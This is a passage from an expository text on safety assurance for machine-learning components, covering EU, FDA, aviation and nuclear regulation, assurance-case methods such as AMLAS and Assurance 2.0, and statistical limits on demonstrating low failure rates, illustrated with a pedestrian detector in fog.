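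Harmonised standards are supposed to fill the gap. These are European standards that the Commission cites in the EU's Official Journal. If a developer follows one, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, although they can challenge this with evidence. Without the presumption, developers would have to justify their own interpretation of "appropriate". However, the presumption follows from the citation, whether or not anyone has shown that the standard's tests are predictive, so an assurance case that cites a harmonised standard still needs its own warrant. CEN and CENELEC's adoption of the ISO/IEC overview of robustness methods does not create this presumption, because the overview contains no requirements.

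The harmonised standards were not ready in time, so the EU amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone the high-risk duties, according to a law firm's summary (Mondaq, 2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as employment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. A system already in service by the relevant date comes under these duties only if its design later changes significantly. A developer that releases a product just before the deadline could therefore avoid Article 15 until it makes such a change.

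Lawmakers' decision to postpone the requirement seems sensible, since developers had no agreed way to meet it. But it also means more products will reach the market without having to meet Article 15, and the later date doesn't guarantee that the new standards will contain validated tests.

Article 15 will not apply directly to the pedestrian detector in any case, because motor vehicles, like civil aviation and railways, come mainly under their own laws. The EU incorporates the AI requirements into those laws, and NPA 2025-07 is the first step in doing this for aviation. The July amendment moved machinery into the same group and gave the Commission until 2 August 2028 to write the corresponding rules. Medical devices remain directly under the Act, so their makers must meet its requirements as well as the ordinary device rules.

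### Medical devices: standards and pre-approved updates

In the United States, the FDA can formally recognise all or part of a standard. A manufacturer may then declare that its device conforms, and the FDA will usually ask for less supporting data on the points the standard covers. The declaration doesn't establish that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. This distinction mattered for pulse oximeters.

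The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices recommends testing on data independent of the training data and reporting performance for relevant patient groups. A robustness test could support an application by showing, for example, that a network still performs well on noisier scans. The FDA would still want to see how well the device performs on data from the patients and clinics it is meant for.

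The American approach is more unusual in how it handles updates. The late-2022 law that strengthened accelerated approval for drugs also allows the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's guidance, the plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their possible benefits and risks.

Suppose a company sells software that flags suspected strokes on brain scans, and expects hospitals to buy new models of scanner. In its plan, the company might commit to retraining the network on images from those scanners, testing each version on a specified set of scans, and releasing a version only if it finds at least 92% of strokes without raising more false alarms than before. If the FDA approves the plan, the company doesn't need a new application to release a version that stays within the plan and passes the test.

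This gives the test much more influence than it had in the original application. FDA reviewers judged the first version on the test and all the other evidence, but for later versions the test may be the only check before they are used on patients. If the test set no longer resembles the hospitals' scans, a worse network could pass and go straight into use. A plan of this kind therefore needs stronger justification for its test than a single approval would, and a way to restore the previous version if results in hospitals are poor.

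### Nuclear power: principles, and no special test

In 2024 the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It sets out principles and creates no new legal duties. The regulators relate the risk of an application to the consequences if the AI fails and to how much autonomy the AI has. A tool that suggests a maintenance schedule for an engineer to check would be at the low end of the scale, and a network that could control a reactor without human approval would be at the high end.

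Nuclear regulators advise developers to start from established nuclear safety and security engineering, and to manage the AI throughout its life. This advice suits an industry that already has safety cases and periodic reviews, at least in the UK, but it gives developers no robustness threshold to aim for. A developer who wants to use a neural network for a safety function would have to persuade the regulator case by case. As with aviation's level A, the easiest course for now is to keep learned components out of functions whose failure would be most dangerous.

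### The rules side by side

The table covers the main regimes. "Test" here means a robustness test on the learned component, rather than a trial of the finished product.

| Sector | Status of the test | Extra evidence required | Duty after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation (EASA) | Binding objective where a special condition applies; applicant sets the levels | Safety assessment, data checks, generalisation bounds, plan for out-of-domain inputs | Continuous safety assessment |
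| Automated driving (UN) | Evidence within the safety case; no pass mark of its own | Audited safety management, credible test environments, track and road trials | Monitoring, reporting and data recording |
| High-risk AI (EU AI Act) | Robustness required from December 2027 or August 2028; measurement method left open | Risk management, data governance, technical documentation | Monitoring and reports of serious incidents |
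| Medical devices (FDA) | Supporting evidence; can decide whether a planned update goes ahead | Performance data for the intended patients and use | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions |
| Nuclear (Canada, UK, US) | No specific test | Established safety engineering; a safety case in the UK | Existing nuclear duties, such as periodic reviews in the UK |

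## How does an argument get from a test result to a claim about service?

When a detector passes a published robustness test, its maker can truthfully claim to have followed the standard. If the standard's tests had a record of predicting behaviour on the road, compliance would provide most of the evidence needed for a claim about service. Without such a record, Bloomfield and colleagues argue, neither compliance nor test driving is likely to be enough by itself. They recommend arguing directly about what the system does, using compliance, experience and analysis of the product as evidence.

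The argument can start from required behaviour, as in the templates Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote for Britain's defence laboratory. The developer first claims that a component has some property, such as finding pedestrians in time to brake. The developer then replaces this with a claim that the component meets a list of requirements, and has to justify the replacement by showing that the requirements are well defined, complete and valid. If the list is wrong, a detector could meet every requirement and still find pedestrians too late for the vehicle to brake in time.

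The argument can also start from known vulnerabilities. The developer lists the ways the detector could fail and shows, for each one, that the design removes it, that something else in the car compensates, or that it is rare enough to accept. When Bloomfield and colleagues analysed the code of YOLO, a widely used object detector, they found unchecked memory operations that could load wrong but plausible weights into the network. A robustness test wouldn't reveal this fault if the weights happened to load correctly in the laboratory. But a list of vulnerabilities covers only the failures somebody has thought of, so it works best alongside behavioural tests.

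### AMLAS: where the robustness evidence goes

AMLAS, the University of York's method for arguing that machine-learning components are safe, starts from the behaviour required of the component. It has six stages, and at the end of each, engineers fill in a template for part of the argument. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues demonstrate the method on a network that detects stop signs in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025).

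1. Scoping: engineers take the component's safety requirements from the hazard analysis of the whole vehicle, without reference to machine learning.
2. Requirements: they translate these into measurable requirements for the network, which must cover both performance and robustness.
3. Data: they specify and collect data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Learning: developers train candidate networks, record their decisions and choose one.
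5. Verification: testers check the chosen network on data that played no part in its development.
6. Deployment: engineers install the network on the vehicle's hardware, test it again there and plan how to monitor it.

A robustness test belongs to the verification stage, but its pass mark comes from the requirements stage. In the stop-sign example, engineers first set a tolerable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. Dividing this by the number of signs a car meets in 1,000 miles gives the tolerable chance of missing any one sign. The camera captures each sign in many frames, so the engineers work out how many of those frames need a correct detection. They then require the network to detect stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames.

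Another requirement limits reports of non-existent stop signs to fewer than 1% of frames. At 30 frames a second, even half that rate would produce about nine false detections a minute. The requirement is therefore safe only if the car's other software ignores brief detections, which is why, under AMLAS, engineers can't set such figures for the network in isolation.

To count as robust, the network has to keep its overall detection score above a fixed minimum across several levels of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign. Those levels make 1,728 combinations, and the data should include every one that can occur. In the example, too few photographs show heavy rain, so the engineers add synthetic images of it.

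Paterson and colleagues also thicken artificial fog until the network's score falls below the minimum. In an illustrative graph this happens at a fog level of 0.5, and they suggest that the developer may claim robustness if normal driving won't involve thicker fog. But 0.5 is a software setting, so the developer still has to establish what visibility in metres it corresponds to and whether real fog of that density lowers the score as much. The AMLAS template has a place for this justification but doesn't supply it. Paterson and colleagues list as open questions how to define precise metrics for safety requirements, how to justify the criteria for data, and how to check that the evidence stays valid in service.

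### Assurance 2.0: writing the warrant down

Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety engineer Robin Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby, requires anyone writing a case to state the missing reason. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) splits each use of evidence into a claim about something measured and a claim about something useful. For a fog test, the measured claim might be that the detector found 96% of the labelled pedestrians in photographs with fog added by software. The useful claim would be that it finds at least 95% of pedestrians in real fog. The writer has to justify the step from the first claim to the second, and record any conditions that step depends on in a side claim that reviewers can challenge.

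Stating the measured claim exactly can expose a mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of American bombers in the Second World War. Returning aircraft had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. Because the count included only aircraft that had returned, it measured the damage an aircraft could survive. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised putting armour where there were few holes, although the count had seemed to suggest armouring the fuselage.

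The defence templates by Bloomfield and colleagues also make defeaters explicit, separating reasons to believe a claim is false from reasons to doubt its support. If the detector missed 20% of pedestrians in a set of real foggy photographs, that would rebut the useful claim, and the carmaker would have to change the detector or the claim. Artificial fog doesn't scatter headlight beams back into the lens, but this only undercuts the support, because the detector may still work in real fog and more evidence could settle the question.

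Evidence is strong if it would be surprising were the claim false. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend several measures of this, including one that compares the probability of the evidence *E* if the claim *C* is true with its probability if *C* is false:

weight of evidence = log( P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*) )

Suppose, using invented figures, that a detector that copes with real fog has a 95% chance of passing the artificial fog test, and one that doesn't cope has an 80% chance. A reviewer who starts out 50% confident that a detector copes with real fog should be only 54% confident after it passes. If detectors that can't cope passed just 10% of the time, the same result would raise confidence to 90%. Testing one detector can't show how often detectors that can't cope would pass. Testing it on a second batch of artificially fogged pictures adds little, because a detector that passed once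 is likely to pass again whether or not it copes with real fog.

Overall, the case must be so thorough that no credible new information would change the decision, although small doubts may remain if somebody has identified them and shown that they don't matter. A fog argument that rests on an unvalidated test doesn't meet this standard, because an afternoon of photographs in real fog could overturn it. Bloomfield and Rushby also expect near-complete understanding of how a system works. They wrote that paper mainly for conventional systems, and nobody understands a large neural network that well. Yet *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the method's manifesto, presents the method partly as a response to machine learning, after existing kinds of assurance case had worked poorly for learning-based autonomous systems.

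### From the fog test to the road

The pedestrian detector in the running example found only 89% of pedestrians in artificial fog. Suppose the carmaker retrains it, and it now finds 1,920 out of 2,000, or 96%. (All figures in this example are invented.) *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the top claim specify the system and model versions, the operating domain and the acceptable risk, and that the case state which changes would require a new assessment. The carmaker's claim might be that version 2 of the detector, in a named model of car, misses at most 5% of pedestrians on urban roads, at up to 40 miles per hour, in fog that reduces visibility to between 100 and 300 metres. The test result supports this claim only if six further claims are true.

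**The engineer ran the test correctly.** The evidence for this claim is a log of the software versions and settings, the altered photographs, and a second engineer's rerun. The most serious doubt is that some of the photographs may also be in the training data, or that the developers may have adjusted the network repeatedly until it passed on this set. In *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, Picardi, Paterson and colleagues address this by having a separate team collect the final test data, look for rare and difficult cases, and keep the data from the developers until development is finished.

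Wrong labels can also distort the score. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which the measured errors of an unchanged medical model fell by 30% when three eye specialists settled their disagreements by discussion instead of majority vote. Artificial fog has an advantage here because the labels come from the clear originals. Someone labelling a real foggy photograph may overlook the same faint pedestrian as the detector, so the score leaves out that error.

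**The argument assumes that the test measures the property that matters.** The car has to detect a pedestrian early enough to brake, but the test counts detections in single photographs taken at various distances. If 80 of the 2,000 photographs show a pedestrian at the distance where braking must begin, the detector could miss all 80 and still score 96%. The carmaker can address this by reporting results for each distance and by testing sequences of frames. It can also check the requirement itself in simulation, which Hawkins and colleagues describe as a common approach. Engineers simulate a car whose detector only just meets the requirement and see whether it stops in time.

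**The perturbations represent the domain.** A documented analysis of the domain, reviewed by people who know the roads, is evidence that the list of perturbations is reasonably complete. The list may still omit something ordinary, such as the pedestrians pushing bicycles that Picardi and colleagues mention, who had caused failures in earlier systems. For fog, the strongest defeater is that the artificial version may lack whatever makes real fog hard for the detector. More artificial pictures can't rule this out, so the carmaker needs photographs taken in real fog, and preferably results from several detectors on both real and artificial fog.

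**The threshold follows from a safety target for the whole car.** Hawkins and colleagues leave acceptable risk to domain experts and regulators, so AMLAS can't supply the target. Suppose the vehicle analysis sets a limit of 0.5% on encounters with pedestrians in fog where neither the car nor the driver reacts. If drivers fail to react to 10% of the pedestrians the detector misses, the detector may miss up to 5% of pedestrians in fog, because 5% × 10% = 0.5%.

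The weak point is the assumption about drivers. People who trust an automatic system may pay less attention, an effect called automation bias. If drivers who rely on the braking aid fail to react to one in five of the pedestrians it misses, the detector can be allowed to miss at most 2.5%. The retrained detector misses 4%, so it would no longer meet the threshold, even though its performance had not changed. Studies of drivers using the system could provide a better figure. Until then, the carmaker could set the threshold using the more pessimistic figure of one in five.

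**The car contains the detector that the engineer tested.** A matching version number and digital fingerprint of the weights show that the file is the same, but not that it behaves the same way. In their stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues assume that the car's hardware needs a lighter software library, which stores the weights less precisely, so the engineers have to repeat the verification on that hardware. Replaying stored photographs on the right chip doesn't test the effects of the windscreen, the lens or the camera's exposure settings. Tests through the car's own camera would cover these. Engineers need to check the claim again after any later software update.

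**Conditions on the road will stay within those tested.** The carmaker can offer weather records, limits on where the feature operates, and a monitor that switches it off when visibility falls too low. But it is hard to show that the monitor works. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) point out that out-of-domain inputs are rare and hard to define, so there is little evidence of how well any monitor catches them. They suggest dedicated tests, including some with synthetic data, and tighter limits on where the system may operate.

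Some hazards will be discovered only in service. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. It became clear during deployment that the system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The original hazard analysis had missed this, so the developers had to reopen it.

ISO's draft on statistical robustness tests supports these claims unevenly:

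| Claim | What the draft asks for | What the developer still has to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Correct test | Test data independent of the training data | The labels are right, and nobody tuned the network to the test |
| Right property | Defined measures, such as the performance drop | A score on photographs bears on braking in time |
| Representative perturbations | A documented domain, perturbations and choice of data | Artificial fog affects the detector as real fog does |
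| Justified threshold | A threshold set in advance, with written reasons | The figure and its link to harm |
| Same detector | A check after compression or a change of hardware | The complete camera system behaves as tested |
| Conditions within the domain | Regular retests on representative data | The car detects unfamiliar conditions between retests |

The draft helps most with running the test and least with setting the threshold and judging how closely artificial fog resembles real fog. EASA's guidance and ISO/PAS 8800 go further on the threshold, but a carmaker can't use either to determine whether its software produces realistic fog.

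### Confidence in words

A reviewer who accepts all six claims may still be surer of some than others. Burton and Herd sort this uncertainty into four levels, which they take from the economist Sheila Dow. The first level is randomness in the world, and the second is the statistical uncertainty of a measurement, such as the margin of error on the detector's 96%. The third is uncertainty about whether the evidence is complete and relevant, including how closely artificial fog resembles real fog. The fourth is not knowing enough about the situation to be sure of asking the right questions. For example, nobody can write a complete definition of what a pedestrian might look like.

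At each level, the uncertainty may be mild, severe or so great that no judgement is possible. Burton and Herd would call an argument highly confident only if the uncertainty is mild at all four. Testing on 20,000 photographs instead of 2,000 would narrow the margin of error but would not reduce the uncertainty at the third and fourth levels. Considering each level separately therefore helps planners see when money for a larger test would be better spent on a different kind of evidence.

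Burton and Herd apply the same scheme to a pedestrian recogniser. Because the definition of a pedestrian is incomplete, they suggest changing the claim, rather than adding evidence for it, by requiring the system to detect every obstacle, human or not, and operating it in a simpler environment.

Verbal and numerical estimates can both mislead, and *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example of each. American officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood "fair chance" differently, which contributed to its failure. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on calculated risks that were far too low, while engineers had serious concerns that they hadn't expressed as numbers.

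### Confidence as a number

The simplest numerical method assigns each claim a probability and combines them. Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in each of five of the carmaker's six claims, but only 60% confident that artificial fog represents real fog. If the doubts are independent, the probability that all six claims hold is 0.95⁵ × 0.60, or about 46%. If the doubts may be related, the probability is between 35% and 60%. The lower figure is 100% minus the sum of the doubts. The upper figure is the confidence in the weakest claim, so strengthening the other five can't raise the total above 60%.

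Multiplication suits this argument because the conclusion depends on every claim. It works poorly where several pieces of evidence independently support one claim, since each piece should raise confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby used to multiply throughout a case, but found that confidence in the top claim was always very low, almost regardless of the argument. Their newer method uses different formulas for different kinds of step. Where a claim is divided into separate parts, one formula averages confidence in the subclaims. Wrongly applying that formula to the carmaker's six claims would give 89%, which almost completely hides the doubt about fog.

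Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA tested 12 published methods for calculating confidence by altering the examples each method's inventors had used. Bloomfield and Rushby report that every method could produce implausible results. In one kind of example, 19 subclaims have high confidence and one has very low confidence, yet confidence in the conclusion stays high. In another, two subclaims with confidence of 95% and 50% average 72.5%. Splitting the stronger subclaim into ten smaller ones, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence.

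Bloomfield and Rushby accept that their formulas aren't very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. They argue that reviewers must first judge whether every claim is true and every step sound, and calculate confidence only if the case passes. A very doubtful subclaim would therefore fail the case at the first stage, before anyone took an average. They call the splitting example contrived, because ten small test campaigns should each justify less confidence than one large one.

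The defence works for Assurance 2.0 as its inventors describe it, but reviewers must still use their own judgement for the hardest decision, where they most need help. In the fog argument, they would have to decide whether the artificial fog is adequate before they calculated anything. The numbers are more useful for comparisons, such as whether a trial in real fog would raise confidence more than another year of laboratory tests. The method also sets no pass mark. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that Assurance 2.0 leaves the thresholds to practitioners.

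A cruder approach is to count defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 5|6 means that the author has resolved five of six identified defeaters. The notation shows at a glance that work remains, but it counts a missing signature and unrealistic fog equally. An author can also make a case look more complete by looking for fewer defeaters.

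### Do assurance cases make products safer?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that assurance cases encourage confirmation bias. Someone asked to show that a product is safe tends to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She wants engineers to try to show that the product is unsafe, starting early enough for the findings to change the design. The carmaker's engineers could easily show the same bias. They might write several plausible paragraphs arguing that artificial fog is realistic, though they would learn more from an afternoon of testing on a foggy road.

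The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case for the fleet with the Ministry of Defence, but had left many hazards open or unclassified. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the case as a paperwork exercise. He concluded that a competent safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss.

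Haddon-Cave still supported safety cases, but he wanted shorter ones that the people operating the aircraft could understand and use. Supporters of Assurance 2.0 have a more direct answer to Leveson. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes actively searching for defeaters and writing counter-cases, which argue that the main claim is false. A counter-case for the detector would list the conditions in which the detector is most likely to miss a person, and somebody would have to answer each one.

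A counter-case should help if the people writing it are free to find problems. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had failed to do its job properly. A carmaker could appoint a separate team and still give it too little time or no access to the test data. The team probably needs its own budget for experiments and the authority to delay a release.

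The evidence that assurance cases improve safety is thin. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha fire of 1988, which killed 167 people, and it has had no comparable offshore disaster since. But the industry also got a new regulator and better equipment, so nobody can tell how much the cases contributed. Civil aviation has an excellent safety record, though its software developers have mostly followed detailed process standards without writing an explicit assurance case. Robustness standards for neural networks lack the decades of experience that supported those process standards.

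A controlled comparison on real products would be nearly impossible, because serious accidents are rare and no company would develop the same car twice. Researchers could more easily test whether searching for defeaters works by giving several teams the same case with known flaws, asking half of the teams to write a counter-case, and counting the flaws each team finds.

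## What failure rate can the test numbers support?

The carmaker's fog argument depends on the detector missing at most 5% of pedestrians. Deciding whether test results support a limit like this involves some easy arithmetic and the harder task of establishing that the tests resemble what the detector will meet on the road.

### A run without failures

Suppose a component has a probability *p* of failing any one test. If the tests are independent, it passes *n* of them in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When this is very small, a component that bad would almost certainly have failed at least once. An engineer who has seen no failures can therefore claim, with confidence 1 − α, that the failure probability is below *p*, provided that

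(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ α

To show with 95% confidence (α = 0.05) that its failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, the component has to pass 29,956 tests with no failures. At this confidence level, the number of tests *n* is roughly 3 divided by the failure-rate limit *p*, so a limit ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests.

The 95% means that if the failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5% (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). It is not the probability that the component is good enough.

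A similar calculation works when there are some failures. The retrained detector missed 80 of 2,000 pedestrians in artificial fog, or 4%. With 95% confidence, its true miss rate on such pictures is below about 4.8%, so it meets the 5% limit. If it had missed 20 of 500, also 4%, the upper bound would be about 5.8% and the carmaker couldn't claim that the detector meets the limit. An assurance case should allow for sample size by comparing the upper bound with the limit.

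These calculations assume that the component stays the same, that somebody can tell when it has failed, and that the tests are independent. Video easily violates the last assumption because consecutive frames are nearly identical. A detector that finds a pedestrian in one frame will probably find the same pedestrian in the next. At 30 frames a second, 29,956 frames is less than 17 minutes of driving and may show only a few dozen pedestrians, so the engineer should count separate encounters with pedestrians instead of frames.

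The most important assumption is that the engineer draws the tests from the operational profile, so that each condition appears as often in the tests as in service.

### When the test mix differs from the service mix

Here is a detector whose miss rate depends on the time of day and the weather (invented figures):

| Condition | Miss rate | Share of test | Share of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.5% | 80% | 50% |
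| Dry night | 4% | 15% | 35% |
| Wet night | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Overall miss rate | | 1.5% | 3.15% |

The detector misses pedestrians more than twice as often in service as in the test. Adding photographs to the test in the same proportions would only make the engineer more certain of the wrong figure, 1.5%.

Reweighting the results by the service shares corrects this but makes the estimate less precise. In a test of 10,000 photographs, only 500 show wet nights, and the estimate depends heavily on them. The upper limit on the overall miss rate at 95% confidence is about 3.6%, compared with about 3.4% if the engineer had collected the photographs in the service proportions. The shares are estimates too. If wet nights turned out to make up 25% of encounters and daytime only 40%, the overall miss rate would be 4.1%.

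Reweighting can't help with conditions that the test left out. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, treat every input from outside the tested conditions as a certain failure, because nobody can test such inputs representatively. If *m* is the miss rate in tested conditions and *u* is the share of encounters outside them, then

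overall miss rate ≤ *m* × (1 − *u*) + *u*

With *m* at 3.15% and *u* at 2%, the worst case is about 5.1%, which is over the carmaker's limit. The detector would probably find some of the pedestrians in that 2%, but the test gives no evidence of how many.

Kläs and colleagues apply the formula to a stop-sign detector that may miss at most 0.2% of signs without giving a warning. They require 99.99% confidence, so the detector must miss fewer than 149 signs on 100,000 test images of stop signs. Suppose 0.05% of the signs it encounters in service lie outside the tested conditions, perhaps because the car is in another country. The detector can then miss only about 0.15% of the signs in tested conditions, which lowers the limit on the same images to roughly 105 misses. If the untested share reached 0.2%, even a detector that never failed a test couldn't meet the target. Kläs and colleagues estimate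 this share from past vehicle locations, recorded images and expert judgement, and let it grow over time as roads and signs change.

### Dividing the inputs into very small cells

The table above has three conditions, and the detector's miss rate surely varies within each. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies the same weighted sum to a much finer division. It divides all possible inputs into tiny cells and uses robustness tests to estimate how often the network fails in each one. This makes robustness results a defined input to the reliability estimate, which few other methods do.

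The method has four steps:

1. Choose cells small enough that everything in a cell should have the same correct label. In practice, the engineer measures the smallest distance between two examples with different labels and makes the cells smaller than that.
2. Estimate how likely the next input in service is to fall in each cell, by fitting a smooth curve to data collected in operation.
3. Sample inputs from each cell and count how many the network labels wrongly. If the cell contains no labelled data, the method takes the network's most common answer there as the correct one.
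4. Multiply each cell's failure rate by its probability and add up the results. The total is the probability that the network will mislabel a random input in service.

Dong and colleagues first tried this on three artificial datasets whose inputs are points in a square, so they could examine every cell. The main example had 62,500 cells.

| Dataset | Ordinary test error | Average over cells, unweighted | Weighted by operational profile |
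|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the main example, weighting raises the estimate from 0.30% to 0.49% because the network makes most of its mistakes near the middle of the square, where inputs are most common. An unweighted robustness score would not have reflected this.

The difference between the weighted estimate and the ordinary test error is harder to explain. Dong and colleagues attribute the low cell averages to the network's robustness. But they also assume that their data follow the operational profile, and if so, the ordinary test error should estimate the same quantity as the weighted sum. With sparse data, the test error is nearly ten times as high. One possible reason is the rule for cells without labelled data, which takes the correct label from the network's own vote.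 If the network is wrong throughout such a cell, its wrong answer counts as correct, and sparse data leave more cells without labels. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a strong assumption if the network does very badly in some regions. For the main example, their upper limit rounds to the same 0.49%, but it covers only the noise in the estimates, not the chance that an assumption is wrong.

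The space of possible images has far too many cells to examine them all. For two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), Dong and colleagues used a second network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers. They estimated the operational profile from the compressed images and tested only a random sample of cells. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure rate on both collections and for an object detector on a simulated underwater vehicle.

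Results were less favourable for a real wheeled robot that had to recognise five traffic signs. Adversarial training reduced its detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that losing so much general accuracy can make a network less reliable overall, even if it becomes more robust.

Dong and colleagues also acknowledge that several steps remain difficult for inputs as complex as images. An engineer has to estimate the operational profile from relatively little data, find the correct label for cells nobody has labelled, and know how inputs vary within a cell. Failures inside a cell may be so rare that finding them takes a lot of testing, and a limited budget covers only a tiny sample of the cells. The method also treats the estimates for different cells as independent, which Dong and colleagues say is hard to justify. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance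 of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) adds that engineers have to set up and check the models by hand, which may not be practical for a large system with several networks.

Like the proofs about small pixel changes, these cells would cover too small a range to include most weather. In the colour-photograph experiment, they extended only 0.1 from the central picture. A carmaker would therefore still need photographs taken in fog and an estimate of how often fog occurs.

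### From a target for the system to a threshold for the network

A failure rate is only useful if there is a limit to compare it with. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives such a limit for an aircraft warning system. As the aircraft taxis, a network checks camera images for No Entry signs, and the system alerts the crew if they are approaching a restricted area.

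The pilots are also watching for signs, so a missing alert would have only a minor effect. American aviation guidance allows failures with minor effects up to once per 1,000 flight hours. An earlier safety analysis of the system divided this allowance among its parts and adjusted the network's share for the average flight, which gave the network a limit of 2 missed signs per 10,000 taxi operations.

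The limit applies to whole signs, and the network sees each sign in 12 images before it is too late to stop. In Pai's design, software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of the 12, so a failure takes 7 or more misses. If the network misses each image independently with probability *m*, the probability of failure is

P(7 or more misses) = Σ C(12, *i*) × *m*ⁱ × (1 − *m*)¹²⁻ⁱ, for *i* from 7 to 12

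where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. This equals 2 in 10,000 when *m* is about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin, which brings the calculated failure rate down to about 5 in 100,000. To check that the measured miss rate is close enough to the true one, Pai calculates that the developer needs at least 26,393 independent test images.

A network that misses one image in ten is acceptable here because misses in different images are assumed to be independent, which would make seven in one approach very rare. But suppose 1% of signs are so faded that the network misses them in every image, and it misses about 9% of images of the other signs (invented figures). Its overall miss rate is still 10%, so it meets the requirement, but the system fails to confirm at least 1% of signs, 50 times the limit.

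Pai accepts that images from one approach are not independent. He argues that the calculation is still a reasonable way to set the requirement, but that engineers have to test with realistic sequences, not reuse the calculation, to verify that the system meets the limit. The failure-free bound requires 14,978 separate approaches to signs without a failure to show a failure rate below 2 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. The 26,393 images can't replace these approaches because they measure misses in single images, not how the misses cluster.

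The derivation also leaves out false alarms and robustness. Pai proposes counting failures under unusual or perturbed inputs toward the same 12.4%, so a network that fails more often in fog is allowed fewer failures in clear weather. He leaves the details to future work. Under this proposal, the carmaker would set one limit for all pedestrians encountered in service and divide it among conditions, instead of allowing a separate drop in performance for each perturbation.

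### Failure rates too low to test

The warning system's failure limit is fairly high because a missed alert has only a minor effect. Limits for failures that can kill people are often far lower, and it soon becomes infeasible to show by testing alone that a system meets them.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to observe one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a 10-hour mission. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails. Testing one copy until it failed would therefore take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years to produce the first failure. One failure would also be too little evidence for a reliable estimate of the failure rate.

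Developers sometimes hope to save time by plotting how the failure rate falls as they fix bugs and then extending the trend. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from six programs. For one program, the trend would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years.

They found an exception for systems that make decisions rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time is about 1.3 years. A pedestrian detector handles many frames a second, so it doesn't qualify. Testing it on stored photographs doesn't help much, even though that is much faster than driving past pedestrians, because the carmaker would run out of new, labelled encounters long before it ran out of computing time.

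Backup systems don't easily solve the problem either. Two detectors that each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000 would together miss only 1 in a million if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can justify this assumption by experiment at such low failure rates. Two networks trained on similar photographs might well miss the same pedestrians.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made a similar case in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. As Zhao and colleagues summarise it, some systems need to be so reliable that demonstrating it through failure-free testing alone would take an infeasible amount of time. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating the most critical systems it covers, but also recognises that showing ultra-high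 reliability this way is very difficult.

This limit applies to cars when the claim is about deaths. American drivers had 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013, according to RAND Corporation figures cited by Zhao and colleagues. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is at least as safe, its maker would need 275 million miles without a fatality. The detector's 5% limit is easier to test, but to turn that result into a claim about deaths, a carmaker also needs evidence about the driver, the brakes and how often pedestrians step out in fog.

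### Adding what reviewers already know

The failure-free bound ignores what the reviewer knew before the test, but a Bayesian calculation can include it. The reviewer assigns a prior probability to each possible failure rate, then updates those probabilities with the test results. However, few reviewers could justify a complete set of prior probabilities, and when the test produces no failures, the answer depends heavily on the ones they choose.

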